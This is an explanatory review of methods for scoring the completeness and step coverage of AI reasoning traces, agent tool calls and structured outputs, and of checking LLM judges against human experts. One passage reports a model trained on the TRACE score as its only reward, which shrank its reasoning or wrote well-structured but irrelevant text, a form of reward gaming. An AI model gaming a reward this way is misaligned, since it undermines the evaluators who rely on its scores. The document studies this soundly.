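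The students also looked for considerations that went too far. When a model planned to add a title and axis labels to a graph, Xue and colleagues classed this as going beyond the requirements, an efficiency problem. A programmer might check for a missing column or label an axis without being told. Whether a trace loses credit for omitting or including such a step depends on the rater's idea of good practice. Professional programmers might have judged these steps differently from graduate students.

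Completeness was only weakly related to whether the program worked. The correlation between completeness and failure was −0.22 on hard tasks and −0.10 on the others, where −1 would mean that failure always fell as completeness rose. DeepSeek-R1 addressed nearly every requirement but solved only two of the 14 hard tasks.

Changing the length of the reasoning gives some more direct evidence that omissions matter. In one case, Xue and colleagues told a model to extend the reasoning from a failed attempt from six steps to nine. The new trace dealt with missing files, empty files and columns that didn't contain numbers, and the program worked. In another, they cut the reasoning from a successful attempt from seven steps to four. The shorter trace left out reading the input file and saving the result, and the program failed. These are selected examples. Longer reasoning improved results at some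 lengths for some models and made no difference at others.

### Key steps in science and mathematics

The benchmark *THINK-Bench* has 1,375 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with an average of almost ten key steps each. It defines a key step as a step that a solver cannot skip and still reach the right answer. The key steps come from full solutions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not directly from human experts. The same model also judged the traces and was one of the eleven models tested, which the paper acknowledges could cause bias.

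Coverage ranged from 47.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 85.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 81.3%, less than Qwen3-235B, even though it wrote the reference solutions. All eleven models covered a smaller share of the key steps on difficult questions than on simple ones. Qwen3-235B's coverage, for instance, fell from 92.9% to 78.7%.

Longer traces did not necessarily cover more of the key steps. Alibaba's QwQ-Plus wrote about 5,700 tokens (words or parts of words) per question and covered 80.4% of the steps, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered slightly more in about 940. Much of the extra text came after QwQ-Plus had found the right answer, when it was checking or repeating its work. Similarly, Gull and colleagues found that engineering solutions that displayed more numbers had barely higher coverage.

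The larger models had their lowest precision in chemistry and their highest in mathematics, but several had their lowest coverage in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 had 94.1% precision and 78.6% coverage there. Coverage may be lower in mathematics because its problems allow more shortcuts like the one in the vorticity question. In the benchmark's own worked example, the task is to find the cube root of $a^2$ when $a = 8$. The key steps are to calculate 8² = 64 and then take the cube root to get 4. A solver can instead take the cube root of 8, which is 2, and square it to get 4 without writing 64. Under strict judging, this solution would be marked as missing a key step, even though the step was unnecessary.

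The annotation procedure was supposed to allow for different valid solutions, but if a single list combines steps from two solutions, a trace that follows one will leave out steps from the other. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping a separate list for each solution and using the one that fits the trace best.

### What counts as a step

The four tests use the same kind of fraction to count very different things:

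| Field | What counts as a step | Source of the steps | When a step counts as covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | An argument that the court ruled on | Court judgment, via Gemini 2.0 Flash | The trace raises the argument or a legal equivalent |
| Engineering | A calculated quantity | Program written by experts | The solution reaches the correct value |
| Programming | A requirement of the task | Student raters reading the task | The trace explicitly addresses it |
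| Science and mathematics | A line of working | Solution by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The judge finds a matching step in the trace |

The most important difference is that a legal trace gets full coverage credit for an issue it decides wrongly, whereas an engineering solution gets none for a quantity it miscalculates. One engineering error can also make every later quantity wrong. If a model uses the right method throughout but miscalculates the stiffness of the two springs as 2,500 instead of 2,000, it also gets a frequency of 22.4 instead of 20, so it misses both milestones and its coverage is zero. In law, a mistake about one issue has no direct effect on the coverage of the others.

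The definitions also differ in how much freedom they give the solver. A programming requirement specifies what the program must do, so any method that meets it can get credit. A milestone or key step belongs to a particular way of solving the problem. Legal issues fall in between, because a lawyer can support a conclusion with different precedents but must still establish the conditions in the statute. The precedents would make poor steps. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions in their data that stood for the same legal principle, while each judgment cited only one or two of them. A test that required the same citations as the court would have marked many sound arguments as incomplete.

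## How are required components and prescribed formats scored?

A program can score component completeness by testing whether each required part exists, has content, and follows the schema, which is a set of rules for what each part may hold. Suppose a template has five parts, and a model omits one, leaves another blank, and enters a strength of 7 on a scale from 0 to 3 in a third. The score is 4/5 if the program only checks that each part exists, 3/5 if it also requires content, and 2/5 if the content must be valid.

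An output can pass all three checks and still be wrong. Here is a small influence matrix of the kind used in Vester's Sensitivity Model, with strengths from 0 to 3. Each row gives one factor's effects on the others, and a minus sign means that an increase in the row factor lowers the column factor.

| | Fuel price | Share of air freight | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fuel price** | 0 | −2 | −1 |
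| **Share of air freight** | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| **Emissions** | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Every factor is present, every cell is filled and every value is on the scale. But the −3, which means that sending more goods by air sharply reduces emissions, should be +3. The mistake also affects later parts of the analysis, where a program that searches for feedback loops would label the loop between air freight and emissions self-reinforcing. The loop is actually self-limiting, because air freight raises emissions and high emissions discourage air freight.

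A perfect format score may not reflect the model's own work. In Pehlke and Jansen's system, code sets the diagonal of the matrix to zero and corrects invalid entries in the decision trees. Other systems use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format as the model writes.

### How much of Vester's method did the pipeline carry out?

Pehlke and Jansen's logistics study, from November 2025, is useful here because it scores the same 100 analyses in several ways. Their pipeline is a chain of GPT-5 calls and ordinary programs, and it covers Vester's nine steps unevenly:

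| Step | Purpose | In the pipeline? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System description | Set boundaries, goals and context | Yes |
| 2. Variable set | Choose 10 to 20 essential factors | Yes |
| 3. Criteria matrix | Filter factors by relevance, such as whether anyone can measure or influence them | Replaced by a call that merges duplicates and checks that factors fit the system |
| 4. Impact matrix | Score each factor's influence on every other | Yes |
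| 5. Role analysis | Classify factors by how much they influence and are influenced | Yes |
| 6. Effect system | Map the network and its feedback loops | Yes |
| 7. Partial scenarios | Explore "what if" questions about parts of the system | No |
| 8. Simulation | Run the scenarios forward | No |
| 9. Cybernetic evaluation | Assess strategies against Vester's principles for viable systems | Replaced by a call that interprets the results and recommends action |

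Five of the nine steps are clearly present, so component completeness is 5/9, or 56%. The score reaches its maximum of 7/9 only if both replacements count. The third step is the more doubtful one, because merging "fuel cost" with "fuel price" is a different task from asking whether a factor matters. Either way, the pipeline's design determines the score, so it would be the same for all 100 runs.

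### Factors and roles

The human analysis came from the IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute, which studied the transport of clothing from China to the Nordic countries. Of its 26 factors, 18 describe the transport system. The other eight concern the company and came from a separate workshop with managers. Each GPT-5 run started from a single question about clothing shipments from Shanghai, and the question did not include the institute's factors.

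Pehlke and Jansen counted a human factor as matched if at least one factor in the run had an embedding similarity to it of 0.50 or more.

| Human factors | Average matched | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 55.5% | 23.1–80.8% |
| 18 transport factors | 62.9% | 27.8–94.4% |
| 8 company factors | 38.8% | 0–75% |

The runs matched fuel prices 99% of the time and competition in the transport market 95% of the time, but they were much less likely to match the company's image or its staff's education. Those omissions are partly due to the prompt, which was about a transport flow and not a firm, so 62.9% is the fairer measure of coverage. That figure could still be too high, because one broad factor in a run can match several human ones and the threshold for a match is fairly low.

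Each factor also has one of four roles. An active factor has an above-average influence on the others and is not strongly influenced itself. A reactive factor is the reverse, a critical factor is high on both, and a buffering factor is low on both. Among matched factors, the pipeline assigned the institute's role 56.6% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four roles. Multiplying the two averages suggests that a typical run matched both the factor and its role for only about eight of the 26.

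Pehlke and Jansen attribute the disagreement over roles to the method, because small changes to the matrix can move a factor from one role to another. This can happen in the three-factor matrix. Ignoring the signs, the row totals are 3 for fuel price, 3 for air freight and 2 for emissions, and the column totals are 1, 3 and 4. The average is 2.67, so air freight is above average on both and counts as critical. If its effect on emissions were 2 instead of 3, its row total would fall to 2 and the average to 2.33, so air freight would become reactive. Two groups of human experts might well disagree by that much. But the study has only one human analysis, so it can't show whether the pipeline differs from human experts more than they differ from each other.

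### Did the pipeline match the human study?

In the study, an LLM judge gave the 100 runs an average of 92.97 points out of 100, almost the same as in the human analysis.

| Criterion | Maximum | Human | Average of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary clarity | 5 | 5 | 4.99 |
| Stakeholder coverage | 12 | 11 | 11.52 |
| Variable completeness | 12 | 11 | 10.87 |
| Causal structure | 14 | 13 | 12.95 |
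| Feedback loops | 14 | 13 | 13.02 |
| Scenario design | 14 | 13 | 11.18 |
| Temporal relevance | 14 | 13 | 13.50 |
| Actionability | 15 | 14 | 14.94 |
| **Total** | **100** | **93** | **92.97** |

Pehlke and Jansen conclude that the pipeline reliably followed the form of a Vester study, but the scenario score is hard to reconcile with that. The pipeline skipped partial scenarios and simulation, yet the judge awarded an average of 80% of the points for scenario design, and at least one run scored 13, as high as the human study. (The paper's text gives the scenario average as 13.02, but that is the figure for feedback loops, and only 11.18 fits the total.) The judge may have given credit for the phased action plan at the end of each run. If a missing scenario step had earned no points, the average total would have been 81.79.

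The judge did not grade overlap with the human study, so its score for variable completeness is also a poor measure of what the runs left out. The least successful run matched only six of the 26 human factors, but no run scored below 9 out of 12 on this criterion.

GPT-5 models both produced and judged the analyses, so the judge may have favoured a familiar style or overlooked the same things the pipeline did. Pehlke and Jansen justify using a model as judge by citing evidence that GPT-4 agrees with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but that evidence comes from chatbot answers rather than systems analyses.

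The comparison with the human score is also weak because the judge graded a packet that Pehlke and Jansen had reconstructed from the institute's report, not the published report itself. Anything they omitted or compressed could have lowered the human study's score. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence that the pipeline performs as well as human analysts. The factor and role results are more informative because a reader can trace each disagreement to a particular factor or cell.

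### Labelling the parts of an argument

Ordinary reasoning text has no template, but an evaluator can look for the parts of an argument. *TRACE* labels these parts using a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A claim is what the speaker wants to establish, data are the facts offered for it, and a warrant explains why those facts support it. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier expresses how certain the claim is, and a rebuttal raises an exception. TRACE adds two labels from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people think about their own thinking. Monitoring covers remarks such as "let me check that", and evaluation covers judgments of the reasoning.

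A small language model assigns labels to each sentence. A sentence scores 1 if its labels form an allowed combination, such as a claim alone or data with a warrant, and less if they only partly match one. The average over all sentences is the state validity, $V$. The program then looks at each move from one sentence's labels to the next. Moves such as data to claim are good, moves such as monitoring to qualifier are bad, and the rest are neutral. The overall score is

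$$\text{TRACE} = 0.7V + 0.3C \qquad C = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_{\text{good}} - N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + 1\right)$$

An invented trace has four sentences: "The X-ray shows a shadow on the lung. So the patient has pneumonia. Let me check that. The diagnosis is pneumonia." If the labels are data, claim, monitoring and claim, the monitoring sentence scores 0 and the other three score 1, so $V$ is 0.75. Two of the three moves are good and one is neutral, so $C$ is 0.83 and the total is 0.78. Replacing "pneumonia" with "a broken leg" would not change the score if the labels stayed the same. The trace also has no warrant, since nothing explains why a shadow suggests pneumonia, but TRACE measures whether the parts are in a plausible order and doesn't require all of them to be present.

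On a chemistry question about how strongly and how quickly oxygen reacts in different solutions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the first half right, then assumed that acid speeds up the reaction and chose the wrong answer. Its trace scored 0.86. A smaller model reached the right psychiatric diagnosis, but its hesitant trace scored only 0.42.

Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, average TRACE scores had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. This correlation is probably inflated, because TRACE's developers tried every arrangement of good and bad moves they were considering and kept the one that correlated best with accuracy on these benchmarks. The labels are also uncertain, since the labelling model had an average F1 of only 0.67 against human labels for 400 sentences, and it did worst on warrants, at 0.55.

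The developers also used TRACE as a reward for training a small model. With TRACE as the only reward, the model's reasoning shrank to a claim and a little evidence. When they also rewarded length, it wrote well-structured reasoning that was irrelevant to the question. Training worked well only after they added a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on school mathematics problems then rose to 84.7%, compared with 77.9% when they rewarded accuracy and length without TRACE.

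### Counting an agent's tools

An AI agent is a model that acts by calling tools, such as a database search or a calculator. Because the system logs each call, an evaluator can check which prescribed steps the agent took without relying on its own account. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, did this for agents following business procedures. If $N$ is the set of tools that a task requires and $C$ is the set that the agent called, then

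$$\text{tool-name coverage} = \frac{|C \cap N|}{|N|}$$

A run counted as following the procedure if its coverage was at least 0.5. Suppose a procedure for vetting a company requires four tools, which look up its registration, verify its address, screen its owners and calculate a risk score. An agent that calls the first two for the wrong company and ignores the results still passes, because it called two of the four required tools and so has a coverage of 0.5.

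The formula compares only tool names, so the order of the calls doesn't matter and extra or repeated calls carry no penalty. If a task requires no tools, coverage is 1 by definition. Branching procedures are harder to score because the required tools depend on the case. For two types of task, Schabert and Peters estimated the required set from the tools used in most of the correct runs, so the reference came from the models' behaviour rather than the procedure.

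When the models received the whole procedure at the start, 31% to 49% of their correct answers on one company-vetting task came from runs that failed even this lenient coverage test, a problem that accuracy scores alone would not show. Giving the models one step at a time nearly eliminated such answers. Across all tasks, it also raised the share of runs that passed the test from 76–95% to 95–99%, depending on the model.

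The threshold affects that conclusion. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, step-by-step delivery lowered the scores of two of the four models. GLM 5 fell from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. They could not settle which result was right, because the benchmark does not list which tools each task actually needs.

Following a procedure can also lead to the wrong answer. In a warehouse task excluded from the main results, a faulty barcode tool's output differed from the official answers in 41% of cases. A model was right 45% of the time when it followed the procedure step by step, and 57% of the time when it could bypass the tool and read the answer from the input data.

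### Step markers and parseable answers

The simplest checks search the text for a pattern, such as "Step 4" or an answer between two tags. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) compared such checks with the content of the steps. They gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, such as adding two earlier results, and told the models to show each step and put the final answer between tags.

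An output was classed as "exact" if it had as many step markers as the procedure had steps. Only 36.9% of the exact outputs had every step right. Some models had copied the procedure under the right headings without calculating anything. Models also sometimes did the calculations but didn't number them.

The share of outputs with a parseable answer (one the program could find between the tags) fell by about 25 percentage points from the shortest procedures to the longest. Outputs without a parseable answer made up 29% of incorrect answers at 5 steps and 43% at 95 steps. They lower an accuracy score as much as wrong calculations do, although some may contain the right result in the wrong place.

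*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a medical model on 434 maternal and child health cases, with a limit of 3,000 tokens per response. One version gave no acceptable answer in 94 cases (21.7%) and the other in 93 (21.4%), mostly because the model was still reasoning near the limit. But in 75 of each version's cases without an acceptable answer, the unfinished trace already stated a diagnosis. When the researchers had the model continue to an answer, it usually repeated that diagnosis.

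The cases came in 217 pairs with similar descriptions but different diagnoses, and a model had to get both right to score. For the version with the most training, the score depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the answer:

| How the answer was obtained | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, accepting only a properly formatted answer | 45.2% |
| No written reasoning | 53.5% |
| Reasoning, also accepting a diagnosis stated in an unfinished trace | 59.4% |
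| Reasoning, with a request to finish if there was no answer | 63.6% |

Reasoning appears to make the model worse in the first row and better in the last two, although the difference between 53.5% and 59.4% is borderline statistically significant. Reporting only properly formatted answers could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether reasoning is useful.

### Structured reports that are complete but wrong

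*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap between form and content. It compares two ways of producing reports that explain an agent's log step by step, including which parts of the task the agent treated as finished and what evidence it had at that point. In one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite filled in the whole report from a single prompt. In the other, a pipeline used the same model to extract small pieces of information, then checked them against the log and assembled the report with ordinary code.

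The single prompt failed to produce a report for 14 of 548 logs (2.6%), with up to 20 attempts per log. The pipeline never failed. Prompting the model for a plain narrative failed for 99 logs (18.1%), in some cases because the log was too long for the model's input limit.

Although those figures are almost the same for both kinds of report, the pipeline's reports were much closer to those a human annotator had written from the same logs. In the sample the researchers compared, the pipeline's reports matched 81.6% of the human entries on average, and the single-prompt reports matched 6.1%. About three-quarters of the single-prompt reports matched nothing. The model could fill in the form from a single prompt, but it couldn't keep track of a long log while doing so. The scoring was strict, since an entry with one wrong detail counted as a complete miss, and the human reports used a schema designed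 for the pipeline, but neither fact seems enough to explain a gap this large.

### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

A required format might also change the reasoning that an evaluator is trying to measure. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with four formats on mathematics, science and logic questions. The formats included JSON, which puts each piece of information in a named field. All six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost accuracy on average. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by about 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding, which blocks output that would break the format, lowered it by a further 1.6. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format without constrained decoding.

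*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found a much larger loss for the same Claude model. On difficult competition problems, Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% with free reasoning to 52.5% with a JSON template. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way. On a harder competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

The two results for Haiku are compatible, because Fan's test was more demanding. It used only the hardest level of problems, and the template required the model to restate the question, list the known values, describe an approach and verify each step. Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing. When Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose, accuracy fell only to 80.7%, so the extra content explains part of the loss and putting it into JSON explains more. Running out of tokens doesn't fully explain the loss for every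 model, since GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as high.

Prescribed formats don't generally harm reasoning. Fan cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found formats had no effect on reasoning in 43 of 48 scenarios. The risk is greatest when a model is near the limit of its ability or token allowance, and newer models may be further from those limits. Both studies also found that the model could recover most of the lost accuracy by reasoning freely first and formatting the result afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

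Neither study measured step coverage, but Fan examined 81 failures and found that weaker models tended to leave out reasoning, while stronger ones made arithmetic errors. A template meant to make reasoning easier to score could therefore lower a weak model's coverage. Formatting the reasoning afterwards reduces that risk, but steps can disappear when a model rewrites its reasoning, as they did in DeepSeek-R1's answers on MedR-Bench.

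## How are the measures checked against human judgement?

An LLM judge's coverage score is useful only if a competent person who read the same trace would give a similar one. Researchers test this in three ways. They can ask two experts to score the same traces and see how closely they agree. They can compare the judge with an expert on each step, which reveals mistakes such as false credit. Or they can compare total scores to see whether the judge ranks traces or models as the experts do.

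A judge can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. Suppose a reference has five steps, and an expert finds steps 1, 2 and 3 in a trace while the judge finds steps 3, 4 and 5. Both give the trace a coverage of 0.60, but they agree only about step 3.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement, the share of decisions on which two raters agree, depends heavily on how common each answer is. If a set of traces contains 90% of the expert steps, a judge that marks every step as present will agree with an expert 90% of the time, even if it never reads the traces.

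Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their overall share of "present" answers but handed them out at random. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that marks everything as present has $p_o = p_e = 0.90$, so its kappa is 0.

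*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of how well models answer legal questions, gives enough detail to work out kappa for a real judge. The judge and human raters marked the same answers from GPT-4o:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge accepted 62.1% of the answers and the humans accepted 72.0%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or about 0.55, which gives a kappa of about 0.74. Two humans who rated the answers independently had a kappa of 0.88.

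Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors. This judge was too strict. In nearly all the disagreements, the humans accepted an answer that the judge rejected, often because the answer was right but not specific enough. If the rates of the two kinds of disagreement (10.8% and 0.9%) were swapped, the judge would be too generous, but kappa would be the same.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are alike. Suppose two experts check 100 steps and each marks three as missing, but no step is marked by both. They agree on 94% of the steps, yet kappa is −0.03. This value fairly reflects their agreement about what is missing, but six disputed steps are too few to say much about either expert.

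Weighted kappa measures agreement on graded scores and treats a near miss as partial agreement. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used it to test GPT-5.4 as a judge of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. The judge and the humans scored how well the answers kept to their source documents on a scale from 0 to 2. The judge's average was 1.67 and the human average was 1.63, but weighted kappa was only 0.40. The averages were close partly because the judge scored some answers higher than the humans did and others lower. On correctness, the judge gave higher scores than the humans on average (1.44 against 1.24), and kappa was 0.14.

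### Krippendorff's alpha and correlation

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with numerical scores as well as yes-or-no decisions:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the scores that different raters gave the same trace. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole pool, whichever traces they belong to. Researchers often treat 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value of Krippendorff's alpha.

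Correlation measures something weaker. The Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, even if one rater's scores are much higher than the other's. In both rows of this invented example, the judge gives every trace two points too many:

| | Expert's scores | Judge's scores | Correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of varied quality | 1, 4, 7 | 3, 6, 9 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
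| Traces of similar quality | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The correlation is perfect in both rows, even though the judge scores too generously. Alpha reflects this error, but it also depends on how much the traces differ from one another. The error is the same size in both rows and looks tolerable in the first only because the traces there differ so much. A research team could therefore raise its alpha by including a few very bad traces.

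### Do experts agree with each other?

If two experts can't agree on whether a trace contains a step, a judge's disagreement with one of them is little evidence against the judge. The legal benchmark LEGIT has the most direct evidence on expert agreement. Lee and colleagues hired seven licensed Korean lawyers, divided them into two groups that could not communicate, and had both groups mark the same 44 traces. For each of 300 issues, the lawyers recorded whether the trace raised the issue and whether it reached the court's conclusion. Agreement between the two groups' scores had an alpha of 0.87.

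That figure may overstate how well the lawyers agreed about coverage. The researchers calculated alpha from the total LEGIT score, which gives 5 of its 10 points for the right final order. Two groups that agree about the order will therefore usually give similar totals, even if they disagree about several issues.

Agreement is harder to interpret when experts give an overall grade. In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026), two senior fertility doctors rated 600 traces on a five-point scale, and most of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers argue that kappa underestimates agreement when ratings cluster like this, and they rely mainly on the share of ratings within one point of each other, which was between 88% and 100%. They may be right about kappa, but their preferred measure is too lenient,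 because two doctors who chose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin would always be within one point of each other.

### Does the judge recognise the steps?

Wu and colleagues checked the judge for MedCaseReasoning by asking a physician to verify 89 of its decisions, drawn from 33 cases. The physician confirmed 84 (94.4%). All five errors came from two cases, and this clustering makes the sample less informative than 89 independent decisions would be.

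The 94.4% also does not show whether the judge credited missing reasons or overlooked ones that were present. Suppose that 40 of the 89 reasons were really missing from the traces. If all five errors were false credit, the judge credited one in eight of the missing reasons, and measured coverage was 5.6 percentage points too high. If all five were overlooked reasons, measured coverage was 5.6 points too low. Either error is larger than the 3.4 points that Llama-3.1-8B gained from fine-tuning in the same study, although an error that affected the scores before and after fine-tuning equally would not create a gain.

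Qiu and colleagues had four evaluators check the three kinds of decision GPT-4o makes when scoring MedR-Bench, with a sample of 100 cases for each. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time about whether a step was effective, 99% about whether it was factual, and 90% about whether a trace contained a step from the case report. The coverage score depends on the last of these decisions. When the models were given all the test results, their completeness scores were only about eight points apart, so a 10% error rate could change their order if the errors fell unevenly across models.

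GPT-4o counted about 95% of most models' effective steps as factual, so a judge that accepted every such step would have been right about 95% of the time. This makes the 99% less impressive. Roughly four in five steps were present, so always giving the same answer would work less well for judging presence.

In both of these medical checks, people reviewed decisions that the judge had already made, so they may have accepted plausible verdicts that they would not have reached on their own. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), which tests methods for finding security flaws in software, used a stronger design. Two annotators independently labelled 50 reported flaws as matching or not matching a known flaw, without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. In the other two cases, the judge had rejected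 a real match. The researchers then rechecked every match that the judge had accepted in the study and found that one was wrong.

This judge had an easier task than a coverage judge, because a known software flaw is more clearly defined than a step in a diagnosis. Automatic measures can also look much worse when checked against blind labels, as the automatic error checks did in the engineering study by Gull and colleagues.

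The LEGIT lawyers also marked the traces themselves instead of reviewing a judge's work. Strong commercial models from OpenAI and Google agreed with the lawyers at alphas of 0.62 to 0.74, a range that spans the usual threshold. Google's open-weight Gemma-3-12B reached 0.53, and the 4-billion-parameter version only 0.20.

In a comparison of individual decisions, Lee and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely missed an issue that the lawyers had found, but often gave false credit because it accepted legal concepts that were similar to the one in the court's judgment but not equivalent. The lawyers were stricter even though they were told to apply a loose standard, under which they could, for example, credit a trace that addressed whether a penalty was excessive but left out the party's specific grounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored the traces for the benchmark's main results, so the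 reported issue coverage is probably somewhat too high.

A judge's size does not reliably predict its leniency. On MedThink-Bench, the small Llama judges were far more lenient than the larger ones, but on LEGIT, smaller versions of the commercial models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, tended to be stricter than the larger versions and so closer to the lawyers. Each judge therefore needs to be checked on the material it will score.

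### Does the judge rank traces and models correctly?

For MedThink-Bench, ten medical professionals read the traces and marked which of the annotated steps each one contained. Zhou and colleagues compared the resulting scores with those from automatic methods. They calculated the correlation across questions separately for each of the twelve models, so the result is a range of correlations. They also used Kendall's tau to compare how the methods ranked the models.

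| Method | Correlation with experts' scores | Kendall's tau for ranking models |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with the expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| LLM judge without the expert steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Text-similarity measures | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve models make 66 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.88 means the judge and the experts ordered 62 pairs the same way and four differently. A tau of 0.06 means they ordered 35 the same way and 31 differently, which is only slightly better than chance.

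Giving the judge the expert steps clearly makes a large difference, for two possible reasons. The list may help the judge detect what a trace leaves out. It also gives the judge the experts' definition of a complete answer, whereas a judge without the list must use its own. The comparison doesn't separate these effects. A high correlation wouldn't show whether the judge scores too generously, so it helps that its averages for the best and worst models were also close to the experts'.

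The fertility study is a warning about judges that have only general criteria. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning that connects a patient's record to the treatment her doctors had chosen. They did this for 200 patients with three prompts. One contained no examples, one contained five randomly chosen examples with brief reasoning, and one contained six examples that doctors had selected to cover the main treatments in detail. The two fertility doctors rated the results without knowing which prompt had produced them, and GPT-4o rated them by the same criteria. For the use and coverage of key information, the average ratings out of 5 were:

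| Prompt | Doctors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 4.30 | 3.98 |
| Random examples | 4.42 | 4.00 |
| Selected examples | 4.66 | 4.00 |

The doctors clearly preferred the traces written with selected examples, for both coverage and clinical accuracy. GPT-4o gave almost every trace a 4, and its scores showed no meaningful difference between those traces and the others. The doctors mostly gave a 4 or a 5, so GPT-4o's scores would nearly always have been within one point of theirs, and it would look like an excellent judge by that measure.

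GPT-4o missed differences that could be clinically serious. In one case, both partners carried a genetic mutation, and the plan was to test their embryos. This requires injecting a single sperm into each egg, because other sperm could contaminate the sample. In the traces written with no examples or with random examples, the conclusion was that ordinary fertilisation would do, since the man's sperm was normal. A more specific rubric might have helped GPT-4o notice such errors. The study tried only one judge, which is now old, with one set of instructions.

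Newer judges do better on average, but a judge that does well on human writing may not do as well on model-written traces. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of written solutions to German legal problems, the judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the average from human reviewers who graded blind. GPT-5.4-mini also passed a statistical test of whether it could stand in for a human reviewer on solutions written by people, but it failed on solutions written by language models. The correlation between judge and human scores for reaching the correct result fell from 0.76 to 0.62, and the correlation for identifying the legal issues fell by at least about as much.

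Part of that drop could be statistical, since correlations fall when solutions are more alike in quality, and the reviewer sample was small. The drop is still a reason to validate a coverage judge on traces from the kind of model being tested.

### Do judges notice missing steps?

Another way to test a judge is to remove steps from a complete solution and see whether the score falls. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started with 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had marked every step as correct and useful, then deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps in each solution. A typical solution has 13 steps, eight of them in the middle, so the four levels remove one, three, four and six steps.

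Three judges then scored the completeness of each shortened solution from 0 to 4 without seeing the original. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores by grading the same solutions when given the full original and the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
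| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The judges' scores fell far too little as more steps were deleted. With 70% of the middle deleted, more than half of each judge's scores were still 3 or 4. The judges were also poor at telling which solutions were more complete. At a given level of deletion, the rank correlation between their scores and the reference scores was never above 0.33, and for DeepSeek-V3.1 at the lowest level it was about zero. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges treat a text that reads smoothly as complete.

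The reference scores come from a model, so they don't measure how far the judges were from human opinion. Some of the deleted steps may also have been easy for a reader to fill in. The most informative comparison is between two sets of GPT-4.1's scores at the highest level of deletion, which averaged 2.95 when it saw only the shortened solution and 2.17 when it also saw what was missing. Some of that difference could come from telling GPT-4.1 that steps had been removed, but the difference is consistent with the MedThink-Bench result that a judge needs the list. The test covers only mathematics and older models, and it provides little evidence about judges that look for one listed step at a time.

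### How judge errors change a coverage score

Two error rates determine how far a judge distorts coverage. Let $s$ be the detection rate, the share of present steps that the judge finds, and let $f$ be the false-credit rate, the share of missing steps that it marks as present. If the true coverage is $\theta$, the expected score is

$$\text{measured coverage} = s\,\theta + f\,(1 - \theta)$$

Suppose that a judge detects 95% of present steps and gives false credit for 20% of missing ones. It then scores two models with true coverages of 0.60 and 0.40 as follows:

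$$0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.65$$
$$0.95 \times 0.40 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.50$$

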